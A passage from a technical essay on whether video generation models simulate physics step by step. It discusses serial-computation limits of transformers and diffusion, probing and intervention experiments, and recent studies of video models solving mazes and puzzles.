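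In the ball-and-wall example, the ball's hidden positions in frames 3 to 7 are 6, 8, 10, 8 and 6. Finding these with a probe would be more informative than finding position 4, which the model needs anyway to draw the ball in frame 8. But a model that applied the formula to every frame at once would contain the same hidden positions. The order in which the model computes them is better evidence, because a rollout must produce the position in frame 3 before the one in frame 4. A powerful probe might also calculate the positions itself, which a researcher can check by giving a second probe only the ball's speed and the wall's location. A probe that finds nothing may be built for the wrong format, as the early linear probes of Othello-GPT were.

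An edit gives stronger evidence. Suppose a researcher changes the ball's position in frame 4 from 8 to 6 and leaves its velocity alone. A rollout would then continue through 8, 10, 8 and 6, so the ball would reach position 4 in frame 9, one frame late. With the formula, the ball would still come out on time, because its position in frame 8 doesn't depend on its position in frame 4. The edit could mislead if it changed the model's record of where the ball started, because a ball that starts at -2 instead of 0 comes out one frame late even with the formula. But this would also shift the ball in frames 0 to 2, where the researcher could see the difference. Whole-clip generators are harder to test this way, because later denoising steps might undo the edit or change earlier frames to match it.

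To test whether computation grows with the number of events, one could add a second wall at position 0 and raise the ball's speed from 2 to 8. In eight frames the ball would then travel 64 units and bounce six times instead of once. A simulator that jumps from bounce to bounce has to compute all six, while a formula can give the final position directly, since 64 is six track lengths plus 4 units, which puts the ball at position 4 again. Running time wouldn't show the difference in a standard transformer, because it uses the same number of layers for every clip of a given size. A researcher could instead check at which layer the correct position first appears, or how quickly accuracy falls as bounces are added. However, accuracy may fall because fast balls are harder for any method, and a simulator that updates once per frame would show no extra work because it needs eight steps at either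 speed.

Changing a constant, like moving the wall, can expose memorisation but reveals little about whether the model steps through the motion. Suppose an opening shot shows balls losing half their speed when they hit this wall. The hidden ball should then reach position 4 in frame 11 instead of frame 8. A model that relies on typical clips may still show it there in frame 8. However, a formula that includes the strength of the bounce also gives frame 11, without stepping through the motion. A simulator might fail the test if training had fixed the strength of the bounce in its transition rule.

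To test whether a model can represent several possible futures, suppose the wall has a trapdoor that lets half the balls through at random, and a lamp lights up whenever one passes. Given the same opening frames many times, the model should show the ball returning in about half the clips and the lamp lighting up in the other half. If some clips show both, the model isn't following one consistent future. But even perfect results wouldn't prove that it simulates, because a model could learn which complete clips are common and sample from them. Variety alone doesn't separate simulators from predictors either, because diffusion models produce varied clips from different starting noise, and a simulator without any randomness would always give the same future.

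The removal test would erase the activity that seems to hold the ball's positions while it is hidden. If those positions matter, the model should still draw a convincing ball and wall, but the ball should reappear at the wrong time or place. A ball that stays still should be affected much less. If everything in the clip gets worse, the erased activity probably had a more general role. If nothing changes, another part of the network may have compensated, or the model may have run a simulation that its output doesn't depend on. The formula would also stop working if the erased activity held the ball's speed.

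Combining an edit with a block would separate the formula from a rollout more clearly. The researcher would again move the ball from 8 to 6 in frame 4, but also hold the model's record of frame 6 at its original position and velocity. In a rollout that updates frame by frame, the edit can affect frame 8 only through frame 6, so the ball should come out on time. If it still comes out late, the edit reached frame 8 by another route, perhaps because the model takes larger steps or never used the hidden positions in sequence.

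## Can a video model compute enough steps in sequence?

A formula can give the position of a single ball bouncing behind a screen at any time, so a model doesn't need to simulate the motion step by step to draw it correctly. For some other processes, nobody knows a shortcut, and there are good reasons to think none exists. Without a shortcut, a model would have to compute the steps one after another to always predict the process correctly. A video model that can't compute enough steps in sequence therefore can't simulate long processes of this kind, whatever it has learned.

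### Processes that seem to allow no shortcut

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all change together at every step. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. Starting from a single 1, with 0s everywhere else, the rule gives these rows:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
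| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 |
| 6 | 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 |
| 7 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 |

The position of the leftmost 1 in this pattern is easy to predict. It moves one cell to the left at each step, so after 1,000 steps it is 1,000 cells from where it began. But nobody knows a fast general way to work out the value of a cell in the middle without working through the rows above it. With a suitable first row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. A fast shortcut that worked for every first row would therefore speed up every problem that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists think such a shortcut is impossible, though nobody has proved it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) calls such problems "inherently serial", because adding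 parallel processors doesn't remove the need for a long chain of steps.

Moving objects can be just as hard to predict. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a computer made only of walls and frictionless billiard balls. A ball on a path stands for 1 and an empty path stands for 0. If two balls reach a crossing together, they knock each other onto new paths, but a ball that arrives alone goes straight on. A ball leaves on a new path only if both balls arrived, which is the logical operation AND. Walls steer the balls from one crossing to the next, and enough crossings can carry out any computation. A general shortcut for predicting where colliding balls end up would therefore also be a shortcut for predicting what computer programs output.

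### Why one pass has a fixed depth

Computer scientists study this with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen in sequence. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any size. Larger inputs may need more gates, but not exponentially more. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Such circuits can add and multiply long numbers, so they can use the formula for the hidden ball. If the usual assumptions are right, they can't run Rule 110 for arbitrarily many steps.

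One pass through a transformer is also a computation of fixed depth. Each layer processes all the patches at once, mostly by multiplying and adding numbers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a circuit of constant depth can compute a layer if the network's numbers have limited precision. A 40-layer network therefore needs a circuit about 40 times as deep, however long its input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone uses in practice. Developers can build deeper networks, but a given network has the same number of layers for a two-second clip as for a two-minute one.

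### Do denoising steps add depth?

A diffusion model runs its network many times, but Liu, Preechakul and colleagues prove that under certain conditions these repeated runs don't make up for the network's limited depth. According to their theorem, if a diffusion model whose network is in TC⁰ can solve a problem with high probability, then the problem itself is in TC⁰, however many denoising steps the model takes. The theorem supports their broader Serial Scaling Hypothesis, that progress on many important problems requires more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation.

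The proof starts from an earlier result about how quickly denoising converges. After T denoising steps, the gap between the model's outputs and the correct distribution is at most proportional to

(d/T)(log T)³ + ε√(log T)

Here d is roughly the number of independent ways in which correct answers can vary, and ε is the average error of the network's denoising predictions. If d stays the same as the problem grows, and ε is small enough, then some fixed number of passes T gives the right answer more than half the time for every problem size. Since the network's depth is also fixed, the total depth of the computation doesn't grow with the problem.

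Running many copies of the model in parallel from different starting noise and taking a majority vote can make the answer reliable. If each copy is right 60% of the time, a majority of 500 copies is wrong less than once in 20,000 tries. Voting adds very little depth, so the procedure stays in TC⁰. Extra denoising steps may improve the output, but they can't enable the model to solve an inherently serial problem.

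As stated, the theorem doesn't apply if d grows with the problem, or if poor training or a different training objective keeps the network from being an accurate denoiser. In principle, a network with unusual weights could use the denoising loop to run any program. This may be why *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) can argue that continuous diffusion models reach TC¹, a class whose circuits get slowly deeper as the input grows. A proof that some choice of weights reaches TC¹ doesn't contradict a theorem about accurate denoisers.

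### Can frames store intermediate states?

The theorem fits problems with a short answer, such as the value of one cell after many steps. But if each frame of a clip shows one row of Rule 110, the clip also has room for every intermediate row. The first denoising steps could determine the early rows, and later denoising steps could compute the next rows from them. A longer clip would then have room for a longer chain of computation.

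Text diffusion models offer some support for this idea. In an example from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), a model wrote 20 binary digits, each depending on the two before it. It settled them mostly from left to right, in seven denoising steps. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) studies masked diffusion, in which a model fills in blanked-out tokens and can't change them afterwards. In these models, each intermediate result uses up tokens, so the length of the output limits the length of the computation.

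For video, much depends on d, which measures how much the correct clips can vary, not the number of pixels. The opening frames of a crowd scene don't determine which way each person will turn, so d grows as the clip gets longer. But if the opening frames fully determine what follows, only one clip is correct, and d is zero however long the clip lasts.

*The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for the case where only one clip fits the draft. The ideal denoising prediction points to the average of the clips that fit, so here a perfect network would give the whole future in its first pass and leave nothing for later denoising steps to work out. No such network can exist when the future takes more steps than one pass can compute. The result doesn't rule out an imperfect network that gets the late frames wrong at first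 and corrects them in later denoising steps.

*Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2026) closes much of this gap. Its theorem allows long outputs and doesn't require accurate denoising, but it does require the network's predictions to stay within fixed bounds, and a small change in the draft may change the prediction by at most L times as much. With K denoising steps, each step changes the draft by only 1/K of the prediction. A computer can therefore guess all K drafts, run the network on them in parallel, use the predictions to correct the whole series, and repeat. The errors shrink so quickly that the number of repetitions depends on L and not on K. If L is fixed, a thousand denoising steps provide no more useful depth than a constant number of passes. The theorem doesn't cover networks that react very sharply to small changes in the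 draft.

A small change to the procedure, called self-conditioning, removes the limit by also giving the network its previous estimate of the finished image. This estimate can change completely from one denoising step to the next, so the network can use it as a scratchpad. Zhang and colleagues prove that a suitable network can then carry out one step of a program in each denoising step. In experiments on image tasks such as line tracing and long multiplication, models with self-conditioning kept improving as the number of denoising steps grew, while ordinary flow matching levelled off early.

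### An illustrative count

A whole-clip generator with 40 layers and 50 denoising steps makes 40 × 50 = 2,000 layer passes in sequence. A physics engine that updates 240 times a second needs 2,400 updates for a ten-second clip. A frame-by-frame generator that makes four frames at a time needs 60 blocks for ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second, and it runs all its denoising steps for each block.

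| Method | 10-second clip | 60-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | 2,400 | 14,400 |
| Whole clip, 50 denoising steps | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Whole clip, distilled to 4 | 160 | 160 |
| Frame by frame, 50 per block | 120,000 | 720,000 |
| Frame by frame, distilled to 4 per block | 9,600 | 57,600 |

The whole-clip count stays the same however long the clip is, so any process that needs a fixed number of steps per second will eventually need more steps than that. But the difference between 2,000 and 2,400 means little, because a layer pass and an engine update are different amounts of work. Most updates only move the balls a little further in a straight line. A simulator that jumps from one collision to the next might need only 30 steps for 30 collisions, which could fit into 40 layers if each collision took one layer.

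The figure of 2,000 may also be far too high. If the theorems apply, the 50 denoising steps don't multiply the useful depth by 50. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues also note that diffusion models lose little quality when distilled to between one and four denoising steps. The removed steps therefore probably weren't carrying out a long chain of essential computation, although most of the outputs that people judge may not need one.

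### What happens when an object disappears

A frame-by-frame generator gets its extra depth by starting each block from finished frames. This helps only if those frames contain the information needed to generate the next block. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues point out that a model with a complete state has to apply the transition rule only once to find the next state. A model that loses track of an object has to go back to the last frame that showed it and replay everything since.

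For example, suppose the camera turns away from a pool table just after the first shot, films a wall for ten seconds and turns back. The frames of the wall don't show where the balls are. Unless the model has hidden this information in those frames, it has to work out ten seconds of collisions in the passes for a single block when the table reappears.

The model can also reuse internal activity from earlier frames, but in a standard transformer this adds little depth. A chain of updates that never passes through a finished frame must end within 40 layers, just as a move-by-move replay in Othello-GPT would have to end within eight. Training a model to predict the next frame also does little to make it track things that can't be seen.

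### Experiments with colliding balls and games

Diaz Chao and colleagues tested the theory by training whole-clip and frame-by-frame generators on videos of five balls colliding in a box. To check whether the generated motion obeyed the physics, they took the balls' positions and velocities from the generated frames, ran the real simulator for five frames and compared the results with the generated video. When the clips grew from 25 to 49 frames, the larger whole-clip model's error rose from 0.67 to 0.88, while the frame-by-frame model's error stayed at about 0.61. With a single ball, for which a formula exists, smaller versions of the two models did almost equally well at both lengths.

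Raising the number of denoising steps from 50 to 200 didn't help the whole-clip model, whose error at 49 frames went from 0.88 to 0.92. Adding layers helped up to a point. In a model of medium width, going from 10 to 30 layers cut the error from 1.47 to 0.95. Frame-by-frame generation also kept its advantage when the walls changed the balls' speed at random, which breaks the assumption that only one future is possible.

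The frame-by-frame models still predicted the balls' positions poorly. In the 49-frame clips, the larger one's predicted positions were on average 2.55 away from the true ones, not much better than the whole-clip model's 2.87. The larger frame-by-frame model's bounces followed physical laws more closely, but its balls drifted from the correct paths.

Hu, Olmeda Reino and Tewari (2026), in *S2PD*, found larger differences in games. They trained models on a practically unlimited supply of clips of Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional relative of Rule 110. The whole-clip model made an average of 9.4 invalid transitions per ten-second clip, compared with at most 0.5 for three methods that generated blocks in order. When trained on a million human chess games, the whole-clip model averaged 51.0 invalid transitions, and the other three methods averaged between 4.6 and 12.3. These figures count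 some errors more than once, because an invalid position counts in every transition it affects.

The chess result bears on the first exception to the theorem, since the model could generate any legal game, so d grows with the length of the clip, yet the whole-clip model still did badly. Lack of depth may not be the only reason. Hu and colleagues suggest that early denoising in whole-clip models produces incompatible events in different parts of the video, and that later steps sharpen these events without reconciling them. Their own method runs the first four of ten denoising steps on small blocks, one after another, and the last six on the whole clip. It did about as well as methods that work in order throughout, so order seems to matter most in the early steps, when the events in the video are still being determined.

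Another response is to do the serial work outside the video model. *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model plans a few key moments in order and has an image editor draw each one from the previous one. The video model Wan2.2 then fills in the motion between them, so if any part of the system works through the events in order, it is the language model. On a test of physical realism, this raised Wan2.2's score from 32.2 to 55.0 out of 100. In a separate comparison on one camera view, the full system scored 56.0, and a version that kept only the first and last images still scored 48.6. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the video model an image of how the scene ends.

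### Approximate answers and learned shortcuts

The theorems concern what a model can do in every case, including the hardest. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases may have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Both points apply to video. Balls on a real table don't form a computer, and friction stops them after a limited number of collisions. A tiny change in the first shot can also change where every ball ends up, so viewers can't tell whether the final positions are right, and the clip only has to look like one of many possible outcomes.

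Transformers can also learn shortcuts for processes that seem to need many steps. Suppose a light is off at first, and someone might press its switch at each of 100 moments. To find out whether the light is on at the end, a network could track the light through all 100 moments, or it could count the presses and check whether the total is odd. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a shortcut exists for every process with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them.

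Their general method combines the steps in pairs. If each step is a shuffle of five cards, a network can work out the combined effect of shuffles 1 and 2, of shuffles 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time, and then combine those results in pairs. Each round doubles the number of shuffles a result covers, so 100 shuffles take seven rounds. The network combines the shuffles with one another before applying them to the cards, so it doesn't roll out the cards' order step by step. For many processes, including the light switch, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the number of steps at all.

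Training can find such shortcuts. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 processes, using sequences of 100 steps. On every process, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy. But on the equivalent of the light switch, accuracy fell when sequences were longer than in training, or when presses were more or less common. A video model that relied on similar shortcuts might handle familiar motion well but fail on unusual scenes.

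Combining steps in pairs also becomes impractical when there are too many states, because the network has to represent what a step does to each of them. Five cards have only 120 possible orders, but a 40-cell row of Rule 110 has about a trillion states, and a crowded pool table has far more.

### What the theory rules out

If the standard assumptions of complexity theory are right, a fixed whole-clip generator that meets the conditions of these theorems can't correctly predict every chain of dependent events, however long, no matter how many denoising steps it takes. It could still simulate a few dozen steps within its layers, or simulate coarsely by jumping from collision to collision, and ordinary footage may rarely need more. Frame-by-frame generators and models with self-conditioning can compute longer chains, but that doesn't show that they use the extra depth to simulate.

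The theory also implies that some tests of finished videos are more informative than clips of a single ball. A model that consistently predicted long series of collisions correctly, in arrangements unlike those in its training, would very probably be computing them in order, because nobody knows another practical way to do it. Neither kind of model that Diaz Chao and colleagues trained came close to predicting collisions this well.

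## What has been found inside video models?

The theorems about serial computation describe limits on what a video model could compute. To learn what trained models do, researchers have searched their internal activity for physical quantities such as speed, which bears mainly on the weak sense of simulation. They have also watched clips take shape over the denoising steps, and the order in which events take shape bears on the strong sense.

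### Depth in an image model

Some of this work began with Stable Diffusion, which generates still images by denoising and was trained only on two-dimensional images. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023) reported that linear probes of the model's internal activity could separate the main object from the background and estimate the relative depth of different parts of the scene. Both kinds of information appeared early in denoising. Intervening on them changed the finished picture, which is evidence for the weak sense. But since these are still images, the result has no bearing on whether a model steps a scene forward in time.

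### Recognising impossible events

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied how two families of model, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, represent moving scenes. Both are encoders, which turn a video into an internal representation but don't generate new video. V-JEPA 2 learned by predicting the representations of hidden patches, and VideoMAE-v2 by filling in missing pixels.

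The encoders processed matched pairs of clips. In one clip of each pair, an object impossibly vanishes, changes shape or abruptly reverses its path. In the early layers, probes told the possible clips from the impossible ones with about 50% accuracy, which is chance. About a third of the way through the layers, accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95%. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. All three sizes of V-JEPA 2 tested showed this pattern, as did the largest VideoMAE-v2, but smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 didn't show it reliably.

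The direction of a moving ball became readable at the same depth, although its speed was readable from the earliest layers. Some attention heads at this depth exchange information mainly between patches close together in space and time. Suppressing the exchange between nearby moments reduced the probe's accuracy on impossible events from 78.3% to 51.9%, but reduced accuracy at classifying still photographs only from 33.7% to 30.3%.

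Many neurons together encode the direction of motion. Each responds most strongly to one direction, and their preferred directions cover the full circle. When researchers changed the activity along a single probe's direction in activation space, the decoded motion was still more than 80 degrees away from the target. The error fell below half a degree only when they changed dozens of independent components together.

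Joseph and colleagues compared these results with five predictions that follow if the network works like the intuitive physics engine some psychologists attribute to people. All five failed, but none of them is strictly necessary for a forward simulation.

| Prediction | Finding | Does a rollout need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The network works out velocity first, then acceleration from it | Both become readable at the same stage | No. This concerns how a network reads motion from a video, and a physics engine works the other way, from acceleration to velocity |
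| It stores horizontal and vertical velocity | Speed and direction describe the code better | No. A transition rule can use either pair |
| Different tasks share the same motion variables | The codes for direction and for impossible events barely overlap | No, though a shared state would be the natural design |
| Each variable takes up few dimensions | Direction takes up dozens | No. A rule can act on a distributed code |
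| An object's motion sits in particular patches | Direction spreads across many patches | No. The state can be stored anywhere |

The failures are therefore evidence against an engine with a few well-defined variables, but not against stepping a state forward in general. An encoder also has little need to simulate, because it receives the whole clip and can compare the frames before the impossible event with those after it. Joseph and colleagues warn that diffusion models may represent motion differently.

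Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, tried to change whether a video encoder represents events as possible. In the 12-layer VideoMAE-base, the best probe for impossible events, on layer 5, was right only 70.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a probe on layer 0. Adding the best probe's direction to the network's activity made that probe classify every test clip as impossible, and subtracting it made the probe classify them all as possible.

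This is weak evidence about the network, because adding a probe's direction at the layer it reads will necessarily change the probe's score. Alam also found that adding the direction at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and concluded that the relevant representation sits at layer 5 or earlier. But the probe was still reading layer 5, which later layers can't influence, so its score couldn't have changed. The experiment also couldn't show whether the change would affect a video, because an encoder doesn't generate one.

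### Physical quantities in video generators

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested whether generators can also tell possible events from impossible ones, using small versions of three open models, Wan, LTX and CogVideoX. A generator normally starts from noise, so it has no internal activity that corresponds to a given real clip. The researchers therefore ran the sampling procedure backward, from a finished clip to roughly the noise that would have produced it, and recorded the network's activity along the way.

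Probes on the network's internal activity recognised impossible events 81.27% of the time for Wan and 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2, averaged over two sets of test clips. Probes on the compressed video that enters the network did no better than chance, so the network must put the information into a form that probes can read. Other probes recovered the starting position and speed of a thrown ball almost exactly in most cases.

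The researchers then added noise to one layer at a time while the models generated videos, and used the probes to judge how plausible the results were. In Wan, noise in layers 3 to 5 reduced plausibility the most, although the probes detected plausibility best at layer 22. So the layer where a probe works best isn't necessarily the one that matters most to the output. The result doesn't show that the early layers compute the physics, because noise in an early layer disturbs every layer after it.

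In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) looked for particular quantities in three larger generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They rendered 200 clips each of rolling balls, colliding balls and thrown objects in a physics simulator, so they knew the true value of every quantity. They added noise to each clip, gave it to the model with the clean first frame, and recorded a single denoising pass.

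Probes on the internal activity of Wan and CogVideoX could accurately read a rolling ball's speed and direction even when the noise was 10,000 times as strong as the video. Probes on the models' input failed at that noise level. Even without noise, a probe on a single time slice of the compressed input video explained only 7 to 12% of the variation in gravity between clips, compared with 41 to 81% for a probe on the network's activity at the same slice. Gravity shows only in how motion changes over time, so the network must be combining information from several moments.

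The information was concentrated around the object. Probes that used just the 1 or 2% of patches near it did better than probes that averaged over the whole picture. This arrangement resembles a physics engine's list of objects more closely than the one Joseph and colleagues found in encoders does.

These recordings show that the models can recover motion from a noisy video, which is different from predicting what happens next. The clean first frame doesn't reveal a ball's speed, so the network must have found it in faint traces of the real clip beneath the noise. When a model generates a new video, there is no real clip to recover, so it has to determine the speed another way.

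One result looks more like prediction. In the collision clips, probes could partly read a ball's speed after the collision from the time slices before it. For Wan, they were 80% as accurate as when they read the same speed from the later slices, and for the other two models a little over half as accurate. The speeds before and after the collision were nearly unrelated, so the probes weren't just reading the earlier speed. But the input included a noisy version of the frames after the collision, and attention in these models runs in both directions, so information about the later speed could have come from those frames. A test for prediction would have to remove everything after the collision from the input.

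Kneifl and colleagues also intervened while the models generated new videos from pure noise. They chose starting noise that led to a ball rolling left, then pushed the network's activity towards "right" during the early, noisy part of generation. This reversed the ball more often than a prompt asking for it to roll right. The prompt worked in 30% of cases for Wan, 4% for Open-Sora and 1.7% for CogVideoX. Pushing the activity towards "left" never made a ball roll right.

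This is good evidence that all three generators meet the weak definition, at least for the direction of a rolling ball. The researchers couldn't steer other quantities in the same way, and Kneifl and colleagues note that their probes read physical states, not the laws that connect them. The intervention also doesn't show whether the generators meet the strong definition, because it changed the activity for every frame at once. If the researchers had changed the ball's motion only halfway through the clip, they could have checked whether the later frames followed from the change.

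### Several routes in one draft

The order in which a video model works out its frames is harder to study. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) reported that Google's Veo 3 could solve mazes and other visual puzzles without special training. It suggested that video models reason through a chain of frames, as language models reason through a chain of written steps. If so, each frame would build on the one before, which would be close to a rollout. But the researchers treated Veo and the program that rewrites its prompts together as a black box, so they couldn't check the order in which it worked out the frames. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Veo 3 did well over short stretches but was weak at long chains of cause and effect, where reasoning from frame to frame should help most.

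In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) proposed that the reasoning happens across the denoising steps instead. They worked mainly with a version of Wan2.2 trained further on visual puzzles. At any denoising step, the noisy draft and the network's prediction can be combined to estimate the finished clip, and the researchers turned these estimates into pictures.

In one maze, the early pictures show a robot taking an upper and a lower route at once, and the upper route gradually fades. In another example, a bouncing ball has four possible end points at first and later only one. A shape that should rotate appears at several overlaid angles. Wang and colleagues inspected 200 examples by hand and found overlapping candidate solutions like these in 72%. The rest were mostly simpler tasks in which the pictures showed a single solution from the start.

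They describe this as exploring several solutions and pruning the bad ones, which would make it more like search than plain prediction. It still wouldn't be step-by-step search like AlphaZero's, because the pictures show whole routes, with beginning and end together. A process that compared these routes and dropped the bad ones would be choosing among complete clips without stepping any of them forward.

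The fading routes may not involve any comparison at all. Because the ideal denoising prediction aims at an average of possible clips, several candidates should overlap at first and then fade anyway. An example with a single number shows how this works. Let 1 stand for the upper route and -1 for the lower one, and suppose that both are equally common in training. If x_s is the noisy draft at stage s, where s runs from 0 to 1, the ideal average is

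average = tanh(s x_s / (1 - s)²)

The function tanh turns any number into one between -1 and 1. If generation starts from a noise value of 0.5 and takes ten equal steps, the upper route's share of the average grows like this:

| Denoising step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of upper route | 50% | 53% | 56% | 61% | 69% | 80% | 95% | 100% |

A viewer would see two routes, then see the lower one slowly disappear, but the calculation does not test which route is better. Any positive starting value leads to the upper route and any negative one to the lower, so the starting noise determines the outcome before the first step.

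Wang and colleagues argue that the overlaps are more than ordinary blur, because the candidates make sense as solutions and because the puzzle-trained model produces more of them than general video models do. But an average of sensible clips will also contain sensible candidates, and training on puzzles makes a model better at predicting which clips are sensible. The example with one number treats both routes as equally good, but in a real maze one may be a dead end. A network that reliably drops the dead end must have some way of distinguishing it from the correct route, and the pictures don't show how it does so.

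### Noise in a step and noise in a frame

To test their account, Wang and colleagues replaced parts of the draft with random noise in two experiments. In one, they replaced all the frames at a single denoising step, and the model's score on a set of visual puzzles fell from 0.685 to below 0.3. In the other, they replaced a single frame at every denoising step, and the score fell much less. They concluded that the reasoning depends on the series of denoising steps rather than the series of frames.

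The comparison is uneven because, in a clip with 30 time slices, noise in every slice destroys the whole draft, while noise in one slice leaves the other 29 intact. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that noise at one step corrupts more, and that the model can restore a damaged frame from its neighbours. If a ball is at position 4 in one frame and position 8 two frames later, the model can easily fill in the missing position, however it worked out the path.

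Wang and colleagues' measurements of how damage spreads are also hard to interpret. Noise at an early step changed everything that followed, but fresh noise at the very start is equivalent to a different random start, which would give a different clip even if the model reasoned perfectly. The network's activity was most sensitive to noise at around steps 20 to 30. They think this is because the model has nearly finished choosing its answer by then. The sensitivity could also arise because noise at that point leaves fewer steps to rebuild the clip, while the network still receives a signal that the draft should be half finished.

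A fairer experiment would damage equal amounts of the draft at a middle step, replacing the first half of the clip with noise in some runs and the second half in others. If the model works out events in the order they occur in the video, losing the early frames should harm the late ones more than losing the late frames harms the early ones. If it works out all the frames together, the harm should be about equal.

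Even that would show only what happens between denoising steps. Within each step, the model's 40 layers could compute a short rollout before the next draft appears. Wang and colleagues studied the layers by replacing the activity of one layer at the first denoising step with activity from a scene with a different target object. For layers between about 15 and 35, this could switch which object the model picked out. That is evidence for the weak sense, but they didn't test whether the network computes the third frame before the fourth.

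### How early the route is fixed

*Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) used similar pictures to find out when a model settles on a route through a maze. An elf has to cross a grid to reach a gift without falling into a lake. For each denoising step, the researchers mapped how much motion the implied clip contained in each square and compared this map with the finished clip's map. On small mazes, Wan2.2's maps were already 93% similar to the final ones on average after 5 of 40 steps.

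They also added fresh noise to half-finished drafts and had the model complete them again. The new routes differed from the original by at most 25% on the same scale, compared with 68% for routes from different starting noise. The starting noise therefore largely determines the route, as in the one-number example.

This seems to conflict with the slow pruning that Wang and colleagues describe, but a high similarity score doesn't rule out some pruning. If 72% of the motion in a draft lies on the final route and 28% on a separate route of equal length, the similarity is still 93%. The studies also used different models and puzzles, and Newman and colleagues found that routes took longer to settle in larger mazes.

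Both ends of the route are visible so early that the model is unlikely to work out one move per denoising step. It could still be running a rollout despite the early agreement, because five passes through 40 layers make 200 layer passes, which leaves room for a dozen moves in sequence.

Success depended strongly on the length of the route. The model usually solved mazes that needed up to 9 moves, but fewer than 10% of those that needed 13 or more. The number of lakes made almost no difference. A model that can compute only a limited number of moves in sequence would fail in this way, but Newman and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation: the clip ends before the elf has time to arrive.

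### Frames as a record of earlier steps

In *Memento*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by making every clip 193 frames long and varying only the number of dependent steps, so clip length can't explain any drop in success. They trained a smaller version of Wan2.2 on six kinds of task. When the model generated the whole clip at once, it always added two numbers correctly, but it got the right answer only 7% of the time when adding five in sequence, and never when adding nine. Averaged over the six tasks, it succeeded 16% of the time with four dependent steps and 7% with eight.

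The researchers also tested whether frames can serve as a record of earlier results. In some versions, the training videos showed the hidden state of the task, such as the running total of a sum or a trail behind a moving ball. In others, the model generated the clip in four separate passes, each starting from the last frame of the previous one. The table shows success rates with four dependent steps.

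| Method | Addition | Maze | Bouncing ball, no gravity | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 7% | 37% | 7% | 16% |
| One pass, state visible | 4% | 60% | 9% | 18% |
| Four passes | 0% | 46% | 1% | 12% |
| Four passes, state visible | 93% | 89% | 29% | 66% |

Showing a running total in the video made no real difference to how well a model added when it generated the whole clip at once. It helped only when the model had to finish each frame before starting the next. This suggests that the whole-clip generator doesn't reason from frame to frame, because a running total should help a model that does. The evidence from mazes is less clear, since a visible trail helped even in a single pass.

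The results also count against the idea that denoising steps work as a long chain of reasoning, since four additions require only a short chain. They fit the theorem that extra denoising steps add little useful depth. But the researchers trained only small add-on modules, on at most 3,000 examples per task, so more training might have improved the single-pass results. For the strong sense, the experiment suggests that these whole-clip generators can't reliably carry out even a few unfamiliar steps in sequence. It is weaker evidence about everyday motion, because the original models were trained on far more of it.

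In *ViDecide*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained two video models on the same puzzles, one that generates the whole clip at once and one that generates it frame by frame. A solution counted only if every move was legal. In FlowFree, where the player joins matching dots with paths, the frame-by-frame model solved 77.9% of puzzles and the whole-clip model 1.1%. In Sokoban, the scores were 83.0% and 50.8%. Most of the whole-clip model's failures were illegal moves. The frame-by-frame model also solved 51% of Sokoban puzzles with four boxes, although it had trained on three at most, while the whole-clip model solved none. The frame-by-frame model therefore seems to have learned something about which moves are possible that carries over to new positions.

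Denoising still matters within each frame. Zhang and colleagues found that concentrating training on very noisy drafts, in which the next position isn't yet visible, raised the success rate on videos of a robot moving blocks from 33.3% to 73.9%. So the model seems to settle each move early in denoising, then use the finished result for the next move.

Qian, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* that a frame-by-frame generator can't undo a wrong turn, so every later frame has to continue from it. Whole-clip denoising can still adjust the start of a route to fit its end. In their tests on six kinds of puzzle, whole-clip denoising succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 34.2% for a frame-by-frame model. The gap was widest for mazes, where the success rates were 90% and 12%. Both scored 45% on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving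 discs between pegs.

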